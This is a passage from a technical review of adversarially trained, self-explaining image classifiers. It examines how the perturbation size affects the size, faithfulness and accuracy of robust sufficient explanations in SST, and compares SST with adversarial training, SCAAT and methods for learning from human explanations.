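Huang and Marques-Silva also remark that the number of sufficient reasons never falls as the distance grows, but their own example contradicts this. It has two features and the input $(1,1)$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, an attack of size 0.5 must change both features to flip the prediction, while at size 1 changing either one is enough. By the duality, there are two sufficient reasons at 0.5 (each feature alone) and only one at 1 (both together). The size of the smallest reason can't fall as the distance grows, and here it rises from one feature to two.

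### Measured growth on fixed networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) varied $\varepsilon$ on one MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 units. A verifier proved that every explanation was sufficient, and the explanations are also subset-minimal.

| $\varepsilon$ | Average number of pixels retained | Share of the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 59 | 7.6 |
| 0.008 | 88 | 11.2 |
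| 0.009 | 119 | 15.2 |
| 0.010 | 153 | 19.5 |
| 0.011 | 187 | 23.8 |
| 0.012 | 219 | 28.0 |

Raising $\varepsilon$ by about 70% made the average explanation 3.7 times as large. At $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the standard deviation of explanation size across digits is 96 pixels, more than the average, so a minority of digits that need hundreds of pixels probably account for much of the total.

Explanation size also depends on the order in which the search tries to release pixels. The averages in the table come from searches that start with the pixels to which the network is least sensitive. When the search instead followed the pixels' order in the image, the average at $\varepsilon = 0.010$ was 231 pixels, which is larger than the sensitivity-ordered average at $\varepsilon = 0.012$. An explanation's size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both $\varepsilon$ and the search method.

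For additive models, one can measure the smallest subset itself. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) did this for three models that classify tumours or assess borrowers:

| $\varepsilon$ (on normalised features) | Breast cancer (30 features) | Credit (20 features) | Home-equity loans (23 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.00 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 1.79 | 2.77 |
| 0.2 | 6.29 | 2.80 | 3.88 |
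| 0.5 | 9.76 | 3.76 | 5.59 |

All three averages grow, though much more slowly than the MNIST ones. A fiftyfold increase in $\varepsilon$ multiplied the breast cancer average by only 2.4. However, the averages leave out trivial cases, such as inputs whose explanation includes every feature. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two lending datasets had too few non-trivial cases for an average, presumably because most reasons were empty. Counting empty reasons as zero would lower the averages at small $\varepsilon$, and counting full ones would raise those at large $\varepsilon$, so the growth over all inputs is probably steeper than in the table.

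### A map of sensitivity

A single picture can show the results for many values of $\varepsilon$. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) does this for a handwritten 0. Its program, VeriX, uses a verifier to find a subset-minimal reason, and the paper calls the pixels outside that reason irrelevant. It lowers $\varepsilon$ from 100% of the pixel range to 10% in steps of ten points, then to 5%, and gives a new colour to the pixels that become irrelevant at each step.

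The deep blue pixels are irrelevant even at 100%, so they can take any value. Lighter colours mark pixels that are irrelevant only for smaller changes, and bright yellow marks those that are still in the explanation at 5%. The pattern shows the shape of the 0. At 1%, every pixel is irrelevant because the network has no adversarial example that close to the picture.

A map with one colour per pixel only works if pixels that are irrelevant at one $\varepsilon$ stay irrelevant at every smaller one. Separate searches don't guarantee this, as the linear classifier showed. But a subset that is sufficient at one $\varepsilon$ is also sufficient at every smaller one, so each search can start from the subset found at the larger $\varepsilon$, keep the pixels outside it free, and only try to release more.

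Wu, Wu and Barrett note that choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the explanation may allow very few pixels to change, and if too small, almost every pixel can become irrelevant. When the reason is empty, they say, a meaningful explanation requires a larger $\varepsilon$. They let the user choose $\varepsilon$ based on the application. For Huang and Marques-Silva, the choice depends on how wide a region the explanation should cover or how much robustness the user wants.

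Researchers also adjust $\varepsilon$ to suit the network. Wu, Wu and Barrett used 5% in their MNIST comparisons but 0.5% for photographs of traffic signs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) used 0.01 for MNIST and traffic signs but 0.001 for CIFAR-10, because they found that network "to be not very robust". Explanations of similar size can therefore come with very different guarantees. With SST, training can also adapt the network to the chosen $\varepsilon$.

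## How perturbation size changes what the network can learn

Bassan and colleagues trained all three image networks at $\varepsilon = 0.12$, which they describe as a compromise. Smaller perturbations would make the learning task too easy, and larger ones could push the complement's images "entirely outside the desired distribution". The same value is a mild perturbation for handwritten digits but a very large one for photographs.

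### How large 0.12 is

Researchers usually express perturbations of photographs in steps of 1/255, the smallest difference in brightness that a standard image file can store. A perturbation of 0.12 is 30.6/255, which is nearly four times the usual bound for CIFAR-10 (8/255, about 0.031) and almost eight times the usual bound for ImageNet (4/255, about 0.016). However, it is less than half of the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST.

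The difference comes mostly from contrast. An attack can darken the brighter side of an edge and brighten the darker side, each by up to $\varepsilon$, which erases the edge if the two sides differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. At 8/255, only differences up to 0.06 can disappear. At 0.12, the limit is 0.24, which probably covers much of the detail in an ordinary photograph. A white pen stroke on a black background differs from its surroundings by 1, so it can't disappear until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5. At that size every pixel can reach mid-grey, so an attack can turn the pixels outside the subset flat grey in any image. A subset that is robustly sufficient at 0.5 must therefore also be sufficient with a grey baseline.

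In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that attacked images with high contrast kept their apparent class even at large bounds, while low-contrast ones changed class at lower bounds. One bound they discuss, 32/255, is just above SST's value. They write that changes of this size are clearly visible and in many cases alter what a person would call the image, so robustness at this bound is "not of practical relevance". In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used 8/255 for most datasets but only 3/255 for greyscale images of kidney cells, to avoid accidentally changing the true label.

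These comparisons assume that SST's pixel values run from 0 to 1, as Bassan and colleagues imply when they describe $\varepsilon = 1$ as covering the entire input domain. But many training programs, including Teymourian and colleagues', first subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the pixel range. If SST's program attacked images after such a step, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.12 would correspond to about 0.03 of the pixel range, close to 8/255. That would help explain why the attack looked so mild in the comparison with post-hoc methods.

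The scale wouldn't explain everything. On RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, the top CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. At most about 80% of its predictions can therefore stay unchanged under perturbations of 8/255, even though the network is very large and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. SST's 90.43% after 53 minutes of training still looks high by comparison, even allowing for the fixed pixels and a weaker attack. The preprocessing step in the released code would show which scale applies.

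### Twelve networks, each with its own perturbation size

Bassan and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network at twelve values of $\varepsilon$ and kept the other settings from the main experiment. The second column below gives the calculated distance that the attack moves an average pixel in the harmful direction. The calculation assumes ten steps in the same direction, each of 5/255, the step size that best matches the main run.

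| $\varepsilon$ | Average harmful displacement (calculated) | Change in accuracy (points) | Subsets that stayed sufficient (%) | Share of image retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −0.13 | 99.31 | 10.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | +0.70 | 95.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | −1.58 | 91.46 | 9.78 |
| 0.12 | 0.116 | −1.96 | 90.43 | 12.99 |
| 0.15 | 0.132 | −1.45 | 88.03 | 11.91 |
| 0.20 | 0.148 | −3.32 | 85.34 | 25.49 |
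| 0.25 | 0.158 | −4.58 | 79.90 | 17.48 |
| 0.30 | 0.164 | −9.92 | 78.88 | 35.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.169 | −5.97 | 70.94 | 19.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.172 | −10.25 | 64.95 | 34.53 |
| 0.45 | 0.175 | −14.68 | 64.95 | 34.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.177 | −14.09 | 68.05 | 31.99 |

Faithfulness shows the clearest trend, falling from 99.31% to 64.95% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and ending at 68.05%. When Bassan and colleagues varied only the step size, faithfulness stayed within two points, so a fall of more than 30 points is very unlikely to be chance. Accuracy drops little up to $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and much more from 0.3 on. A value of 0.12 seems reasonable, but 0.05 looks better on every measure except the strictness of the test. At 0.05, the network gained accuracy, kept nine pixels and had sufficient subsets for 95% of images.

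The rows for 0.4 and 0.45 have the same faithfulness and explanation size to two decimal places, but different accuracies. Separately trained networks would rarely agree this closely on both measures, so someone probably copied two values into the wrong row. The overall trend doesn't depend on these values.

Explanation size is much harder to interpret. It averages 12% of the image over the six smallest values of $\varepsilon$ and 29% over the six largest, but it rises and falls across the range. The network trained at 0.01 kept about 104 of 1,024 pixels, and the one trained at 0.05 kept nine. Few CIFAR-10 images should need 104 fixed pixels to keep the prediction the same when the other pixels change by 0.01, so most of those 104 were probably unnecessary.

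### Why retraining breaks the pattern

For a fixed network $f$, the size $k_f(\varepsilon)$ of the smallest sufficient subset can't decrease as $\varepsilon$ grows. But each row of the table uses a different network $f_\varepsilon$, and the theory does not relate $k_{f_{0.01}}(0.01)$ to $k_{f_{0.05}}(0.05)$. SST also returns a learned subset, which need not be the smallest.

The linear classifier from the previous section, with weights 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and a score of 1.5, needs one fixed feature at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Suppose training at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ changes the weights to 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and adjusts the constant to keep the score at 1.5. An attack on all four features can now lower the score by at most 1.25, so no feature has to stay fixed and the smallest sufficient subset is empty, even though the perturbation is twice as large.

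In an example from ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues trained networks at perturbation sizes of 8/255 and 16/255 and attacked each one at both sizes. TRADES, the other method in the table, trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked version.

| Training method | $\varepsilon$ in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 (%) | Accuracy under attack at 16/255 (%) |
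|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 49.03 | 15.77 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.66 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.63 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.64 | 10.10 |

Within each row, accuracy falls as the attack grows, as it should for a fixed network. Accuracy follows no such pattern between rows. With PGD, training at 16/255 made the network more robust to attacks of that size, but with TRADES it made the network less robust at both attack sizes.

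The SST table has only one test per network, so it can't separate the effect of a harder test from the effect of different training. Attacking each of the twelve networks at all twelve sizes would separate them without further training. It would also check the attack itself. If a network's faithfulness rose as $\varepsilon$ grew, with its subsets unchanged, the attack at the larger size must have missed perturbations that the attack at the smaller size found. Each network's results could then be averaged across sizes. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) does this for accuracy and calls the average from zero up to the target size *expected robustness*.

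### What a network can give up

Bassan and colleagues expect a larger $\varepsilon$ to make explanations larger or less faithful, or predictions less accurate, depending on the weights of the losses. A model that Addepalli and colleagues take from Tsipras and colleagues illustrates this trade-off. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label, say, 90% of the time, and each of $d$ weak features is a random number with mean $\alpha y$ and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the average of all of them is very reliable if $d$ is large. With $\alpha = 3/\sqrt d$, the sign of the average is correct 99.9% of the time.

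An attack of size $\varepsilon$ on every weak feature moves their average by $\varepsilon$ toward the wrong answer. The classifier that averages them is then right in a share of cases equal to

$$\Phi\big(3 - 3\varepsilon/\alpha\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 93% at $\varepsilon = \alpha/2$, 50% at $\varepsilon = \alpha$ and almost zero at $\varepsilon = 2\alpha$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time, and no attack smaller than 1 affects it. Of the two, adversarial training should therefore favour the strong feature once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $0.57\alpha$, and clean accuracy drops by ten points at once.

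SST adds another option because it can hold some of the weak features fixed. If it fixes a share $r$ of them, the attack moves the average by only $(1-r)\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 2\alpha$, fixing 75% of the weak features keeps accuracy at 93% under attack and 99.9% on clean inputs. The network can therefore stay accurate by giving a very large explanation. It can also select a small subset of weak features, but that subset is not sufficient under attack. A high penalty per feature pushes the network toward the strong feature or toward unfaithful explanations.

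On CIFAR-10, the runs with larger explanations mostly lost more accuracy too, so the results don't look like a clean trade-off of this kind. The same is true with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.12, where explanation size and loss of accuracy have a correlation of about 0.86 across the ten runs with different step sizes. Unfinished training would produce this pattern, because explanations shrink during training while accuracy rises. If larger perturbations slow learning, part of the growth in explanation size may come from slow training instead of a greater need for fixed pixels.

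### Whether the attack gets weaker

Bassan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy at very large $\varepsilon$ to a loss of effectiveness in gradient attacks. A gradient describes the slope of the loss at one point, and it becomes a worse guide as the attack moves away from that point. Teymourian and colleagues measure this with the cosine similarity between the gradient before a step and the gradient after it, which they call PertAlign. For small steps of size $\alpha$,

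$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_\perp\|^2,$$

where $h_\perp$ depends on how strongly the loss surface curves sideways, away from the gradient. With the same curvature, a step of 0.12 would misalign the gradients about 15 times as much as a step of 8/255. PGD's smaller steps reduce the problem.

A simpler cause is also possible: the attack could not reach most of the larger ranges if the number and size of the steps stayed the same in all twelve runs, as the description suggests. From $\varepsilon = 0.12$ to 0.5, the range grows more than fourfold, but the average harmful displacement grows only from 0.116 to 0.177. With the stated step size of 0.01, the displacement would reach only 0.095. Most of the change at 0.5 would then come from the random start, so that row would be closer to a test with noise than to a worst case. More steps might greatly lower the faithfulness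 in that row.

Bassan and colleagues did not measure the strength of the attack at different sizes. They cite Addepalli and colleagues on the weakening of gradients, but Addepalli and colleagues mainly blame a different problem, attacked images that have changed class. They also mention a finding by Shaeiri and colleagues that the loss saturates very early in training at large perturbations. At 16/255, their gradient attack was still stronger than an attack based on random search, reducing the accuracy of the PGD network trained at 8/255 to 15.77%, compared with 26.47% for random search. Recording PertAlign during SST training would be a way to look for the effect with little extra computation, because training already computes nearly everything PertAlign requires.

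A network can also adapt to a particular perturbation size. Teymourian and colleagues call this *epsilon overfitting* and describe it in networks trained on one-step attacks. One network trained at 8/255 did well against a one-step attack of size 6/255 but badly against one of size 2/255. This doesn't contradict the rule for fixed networks, because each one-step attack tests only one point in the ball. The network had learned to be right near the points where the attack usually landed but was easy to fool in between. When this happens, accuracy under PGD can fall to almost zero while accuracy under the one-step attack rises.

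Ten-step training is less prone to this failure. But each SST network was tested only against the attack and perturbation size used in its training, so the tests could miss such overfitting completely. Teymourian and colleagues avoid the overfitting by drawing a random step size for each pixel value. In SST, varying $\varepsilon$ during training might similarly yield subsets that remain sufficient across a range of perturbation sizes.

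### When the image no longer shows its class

At large $\varepsilon$, an attack can remove the evidence for the correct class or add evidence for another. Addepalli and colleagues show a picture of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack of size 16/255. Ordinary adversarial training still trains the network to answer "frog", which conflicts with what it learns from real pictures of deer. They find that images that change like this come mainly from attacks on robust networks. Attacks on ordinary networks exploit patterns that mean little to people, so the attacked image looks like the original with added noise.

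Human tests suggest that this problem already exists at the usual bounds. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also misclassified many of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled the network now leading RobustBench. At almost four times the usual bound, a full-strength attack on a robust network should produce many more such images, though SST's fixed pixels may preserve some evidence of the original class.

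To reduce the conflict, Addepalli and colleagues changed the training targets for some images with large perturbations. Each target mixes the network's prediction for the clean image with its prediction for a more strongly attacked version, which allows the network's output to change partly under attack. For other images, they required the attack to keep the image perceptually similar to the original. They also started training with small perturbations and gradually increased them. The resulting ResNet-18 had 80.24% accuracy on clean images and 22.73% under attack at 16/255.

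In the ablations, clean accuracy was 77.16% without the new targets and the similarity requirement, and 71.64% with a fixed 16/255 from the start. The gradual increase therefore recovered 5.5 points, and the new targets and similarity requirement recovered about 3. Both measures slightly reduced accuracy under attack at 16/255, which was 25.91% with neither. Conflicting labels seem to reduce clean accuracy, but on this evidence starting with large perturbations reduced it more.

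SST's faithfulness loss has the same conflict. If an attack makes the complement of a frog picture resemble a deer, the network must still predict "frog" from the few pixels that stayed fixed. To succeed, it must learn to ignore evidence that a person would consider decisive. Its subset would then be robustly sufficient, but partly because training made the network insensitive to the other pixels. A softer target would avoid this, but it would also allow the prediction to change under attack, so the subset could no longer be called robustly sufficient.

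How much evidence survives also depends on the task. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) describes adversarial training of networks that distinguish generated images from real ones. At 8/255, the loss under PGD training stayed near 0.69, the value for random guessing between two classes, and smaller perturbations didn't help. The traces an image generator leaves are probably so faint that even a small attack can erase or imitate them. For a task like this, SST might have no useful $\varepsilon$ unless it kept a large part of the image.

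### Starting from a pretrained network

Ngnawé and colleagues studied adversarial training that starts from an ordinary pretrained network, as SST's did on ImageNet. They fine-tuned six pretrained networks on five datasets. In the gradual runs, $\varepsilon$ was zero at first and then rose steadily to its target. The ResNet-50 reached the following clean accuracies (in %).

| Dataset | 4/255, fixed | 4/255, gradual | 8/255, fixed | 8/255, gradual |
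|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8.40 | 53.10 | 1.30 | 42.80 |
| Cars | 4.20 | 70.00 | 1.50 | 57.10 |
| Birds | 49.19 | 70.06 | 30.89 | 59.49 |
| Dogs | 57.05 | 69.11 | 27.14 | 50.89 |
| Caltech (varied objects) | 67.47 | 76.55 | 53.59 | 67.56 |

Networks trained with a fixed perturbation often took many passes through the data to begin learning the new task. One network at 4/255 started learning around pass 10 on Caltech, around pass 25 on Cars and after pass 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays were correlated with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%. Gradually increasing the perturbation removed most of the damage but sometimes slightly reduced robustness at the target size. For example, the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack on Caltech at 8/255 fell from 26.78% to 23.01%.

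SST's ResNet-50 trained at 30.6/255 and lost only 4.7 points of accuracy. Its training loss includes the clean images at full weight, whereas the networks in the table trained only on attacked ones, and the ResNet-50 had probably learned the ImageNet classes before SST began. These advantages can explain why it stayed accurate, but they don't as easily explain why 80.88% of its predictions stayed the same under an attack of that size with less than half a percent of the image fixed.

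Increasing $\varepsilon$ gradually during training seems worth trying, though Bassan and colleagues don't mention it. An SST network has to learn the classes, resist an attack and select pixels all at once, and early in training the selected pixels are mostly arbitrary. Starting with small perturbations would let the network learn the classes before the attack becomes severe.

### What noise and black pixels show about distortion

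Bassan and colleagues avoid a larger $\varepsilon$ because distorted images fall outside the intended distribution. The CIFAR-10 runs with unbounded noise and with black pixels test this indirectly. Both networks kept about half the image, and the rest of the pixels retained nothing from the original, yet only 15.95% of the subsets were sufficient with noise, compared with 89.77% with black pixels.

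Neither the amount of lost evidence nor the strangeness of the images easily explains this difference. Both networks received about half of the original pixels, and a photograph with half its pixels painted black is as unlike the training data as one with half randomised. Being off-distribution therefore does not by itself prevent a network from learning to classify an image.

The likely reason is that black filling makes removed pixels easy to distinguish from retained ones. Random values can look like real ones, and a convolutional network such as ResNet combines each pixel with its neighbours in the first layer, so noise next to a retained pixel corrupts its signal too. Black filling may also have helped by leaking information about the class. The network selected which pixels to keep, so their pattern could depend on the class, and black filling leaves that pattern visible while noise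 largely hides it.

Each result in this comparison comes from one run. Bassan and colleagues also don't report accuracy for either network, so the high faithfulness with black may have come with a considerable loss of accuracy.

The noise run is also relevant to the attack at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where 68.05% of the subsets were sufficient although the network kept only 32% of the image. An attack strong enough to flatten the complement to grey would have left no more of the picture visible there than random filling does. But noise of up to 0.5 around the original values leaves the picture partly recoverable, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise. The result is another sign that the attack left much of the image intact.

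### Training on unreal inputs

Bassan and colleagues present training on mixed inputs as a way to reduce the off-distribution problem, and in one sense it does. Hase and colleagues objected that an ordinary network never learned to handle such inputs, but an SST network is trained on millions of them.

But the loss requires only that the prediction stay the same. A network can satisfy this by relying on the retained pixels in ordinary photographs too, in which case the explanation describes its normal behaviour. It can also learn to recognise altered images and handle them differently. Testing only altered images doesn't show which has happened. On MNIST, training on one kind of alteration clearly did not carry over to another, as the attack-trained network did little better than guessing on a black background.

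For Hase and colleagues, adding randomly masked texts to the training cost about 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets. On one dataset of short film-review sentences, they could try every possible subset of words and so find the best explanation of the permitted size for each sentence. They scored explanations by how much the model's confidence fell when only the retained words remained:

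| Method | Fall in confidence, ordinary model (points) | Fall in confidence, model trained on masked text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset tried | −0.91 | 2.68 |
| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 17.69 |

With the best subsets, the ordinary model was slightly more confident than with the full sentence. The model trained on masked text lost some confidence, which seems more sensible when most of the sentence is missing, but its explanations score worse on the usual sufficiency measure. If training on masked text makes this measure more trustworthy, then some of the ordinary model's apparent advantage came from its odd behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A better sufficiency score therefore does not always mean a better explanation, even for networks trained directly to improve that score, such as SST's.

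According to Bassan and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues trained language models on arbitrarily chosen subsets of the input in 2021. SST uses learned subsets instead, which avoids hiding important words at random but covers fewer cases. The network becomes familiar with mixed inputs built from its own selections, so a user who wants to know whether another subset would also have been sufficient may have to test it on unfamiliar inputs. This matters little under a bounded attack on MNIST, where almost any small subset leaves nearly the same image, but it matters more when black pixels or MASK tokens replace most of the input.

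A small $\varepsilon$ keeps mixed inputs close to real ones, but more images then have no adversarial example, so the empty subset is sufficient for them. An alternative is to fill the complement with plausible content. Hase and colleagues tried this for text, using a pretrained language model to propose replacements for the hidden words and averaging the classifier's predictions over ten proposals. This took more than ten times as long as the simpler ways of hiding words. There are also theoretical obstacles. *Hard to Explain*, a 2024 paper by Amir, Bassan and Katz, studies how computationally hard it is to interpret a model when explanations have to respect the distribution of its data.

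## Other ways to choose which features the attack leaves alone

In SST, the network's own explanation output determines which features the attack can't change. Other training methods use simpler rules. Ordinary adversarial training protects no features, a method called SCAAT protects those that a saliency map ranks highest, and methods for learning from human explanations attack only the features people have marked as irrelevant. None of these methods returns a sufficient subset with each prediction, so their results mostly concern sparsity or accuracy rather than faithfulness.

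### Protecting nothing

Ordinary adversarial training lets the attack change every pixel, yet the resulting network tends to rely on fewer of them. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, which appeared in its final form in 2020, explains this for one-layer models. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With a label $y$ of +1 or −1, common losses have the form $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. The worst $\ell_\infty$ attack moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction hurts, so the attacked loss is

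$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big).$$

The attack therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Its effect on a single weight depends on the feature's strength $a_i$, the average of $y x_i$ after centring. Suppose the weight has the right sign and the feature is independent of the others once the label is known. In one training step, the size of the weight then changes on average by at most

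$$\bar g'\,(|a_i| - \varepsilon),$$

where $\bar g'$ is the average slope of $g$ and is never negative. Take a feature that averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other. At $\varepsilon = 0.12$ its weight shrinks, while a feature of strength 0.3 can keep a large weight. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks faster still. The theorem describes one average step and does not say where training ends up.

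In these models, sparse weights also produce sparse attributions. The paper uses integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. So a feature with zero weight gets a score of zero.

The experiments measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all features have equal scores and approaches 1 when one feature has the entire score. The table compares adversarial training with ordinary training plus a direct penalty on the absolute weights. Each gain is relative to ordinary training.

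| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost (points) | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

On the one-layer mushroom and spam models, the weight penalty does almost as well, as the formula suggests it should. It barely helps the image models, which are deep networks, so something other than small weights must make their attributions sparse.

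Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation for networks with one hidden layer. A small $\ell_\infty$ attack changes the output by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, so adversarial training penalises that sum instead of the weights. They prove a version of this for the limit in which the data and the width of the network grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The trained networks then approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, minimises

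$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$. Penalties on absolute values tend to push small entries to zero. An attack bounded in the $\ell_2$ norm penalises the ordinary length of the gradient instead, which has no such tendency, and in their experiments $\ell_2$ training did not make gradients sparser.

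The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training that matches the standard version only for certain losses, and it requires weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) to shrink at the same rate as $\varepsilon$. But Lunk and colleagues also found sparser gradients in larger networks, namely ResNets adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even at perturbation sizes small enough to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged.

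Sparse gradients should also make robust sufficient reasons smaller. The linear classifier from earlier sections has weights 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and a score of 1.5, and it needs two fixed features at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If the same total weight were spread evenly, with 1.875 on each feature, an attack on all four would be just as strong. But any two free features could then lower the score by 1.875, which is more than 1.5, so three features would have to stay fixed. Some of the reduction in explanation size that Wu and colleagues measured after adversarial training may come from weight being concentrated on fewer features, and the rest from a smaller total effect.

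A sparse map can still be an unreliable guide to the network. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured instability by comparing how much a map changes with how much the network's outputs change. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made plain gradient maps sparser, raising their Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68, but instability also rose from 2.33 to 2.55 and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, instability rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Blurring the activations in an early layer reduced it to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST, but only to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from blurred networks as more sufficient, but they were judging the maps' appearance, not testing whether the prediction holds.

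### Protecting what a saliency map highlights

*SCAAT* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses the attribution map to choose which parts of each training image to attack. It computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to every pixel, takes absolute values and averages them over small regions. It then attacks only the share $q$ of the image with the lowest averages. This selection needs no extra output and no gradient through a threshold, so it avoids the difficulty with SST's selection scores.

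The attack takes four PGD steps and looks for the change $\delta^*$ that moves the network's class probabilities furthest from those for the clean image. The training loss is

$$L_{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x+\delta^*)\,\|\,f(x)\big), \qquad D(P\|Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_c P_c \log_2 (P_c/Q_c)$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Xu and colleagues call $D$ the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their formula is a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence. The actual Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two and never exceeds 1, while $D$ has no upper limit. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class problem. $D$ is then about 0.39, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about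 0.09.

The prediction in this example is still "cat", so a sufficiency test would count the attack as a failure. The loss still penalises the network, because the probabilities have changed. SCAAT uses $D$ for both the attack and the loss, so it also avoids the mismatch in SST between an attack on the correct label and a loss based on the network's own prediction. At the clean image, $D$ and its gradient are both zero, so the attack needs a random start to have a direction to follow.

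The network can do without more of some images than others, so each image has its own $q$. Every $q$ starts at the same value and stays there for a warm-up period. It then rises by a small step whenever the network classifies the attacked image correctly and falls by the same step whenever it does not, within set limits. As a result, $q$ settles near the point where the attack begins to succeed. For an image that the network classifies correctly, $1-q$ then roughly estimates how much has to stay fixed, given the map's ranking. SST has no such feedback for individual images and uses a single penalty per feature for the entire dataset.

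On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, adapting $q$ gave 68.2% accuracy, and a fixed share gave 67.1%. Xu and colleagues also compared SCAAT with *saliency-guided training*, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2021. That method also changes low-saliency features during training, but in a fixed way instead of searching for the worst change. The test replaced 20% of each image's regions with random pixels over 20 steps and averaged the drop in the class score across those steps.

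| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Regular training | Saliency-guided | SCAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 68.7 | 65.3 | 68.2 |
| Fall in score, least salient regions first | 0.0852 | 0.0421 | 0.00098 |
| Fall in score, most salient first (calculated) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Ratio of the two falls | 3.84 | 5.13 | 321 |

The ratio is the paper's main measure of faithfulness, and it improves more than eightyfold over regular training. Nearly all of this comes from the small denominator, because the SCAAT network no longer relies on the lowest-ranked pixels. Removing the most salient regions hurts it about as much as it hurts the ordinary network, so the map has not become much better at finding the pixels that matter most. On CIFAR-10, the fall from removing the most salient regions even shrank, from about 0.48 to 0.17.

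The test also leaves at least 80% of the image in place, so it is good evidence that the least salient fifth is dispensable but little evidence about whether a subset as small as SST's would be enough.

The map and the attack reinforce each other. The attack targets pixels with small gradients, so the network learns to ignore them and their gradients shrink further. A partly arbitrary ranking from early in training could therefore become permanent. The instability that Bhusal and colleagues measured suggests the opposite problem, in which the protected set changes from one pass to the next even though the predictions don't. Recording how much the set changes during training would show which problem occurs.

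SCAAT is fairly fast to train. Training took about 2.5 times as long as usual with four attack steps and 1.4 times as long with one. The Gini index was 0.455 after regular training, 0.578 with one step and 0.601 with four, so a single step gives most of the gain in sparsity. SST with ten steps took 7.6 times as long per pass on ImageNet.

### Attacking what people have marked as irrelevant

Neither SCAAT nor SST uses information about which features should matter. If a network has learned to diagnose pneumonia from a hospital's tag on a chest X-ray, a saliency map will highlight the tag, so SCAAT will leave it unperturbed. SST could also select the tag as its sufficient reason.

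Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, get this information from people. Each training image comes with a mask $m$ that is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere. The network then minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y,m)} \Big[ L\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+m\odot\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

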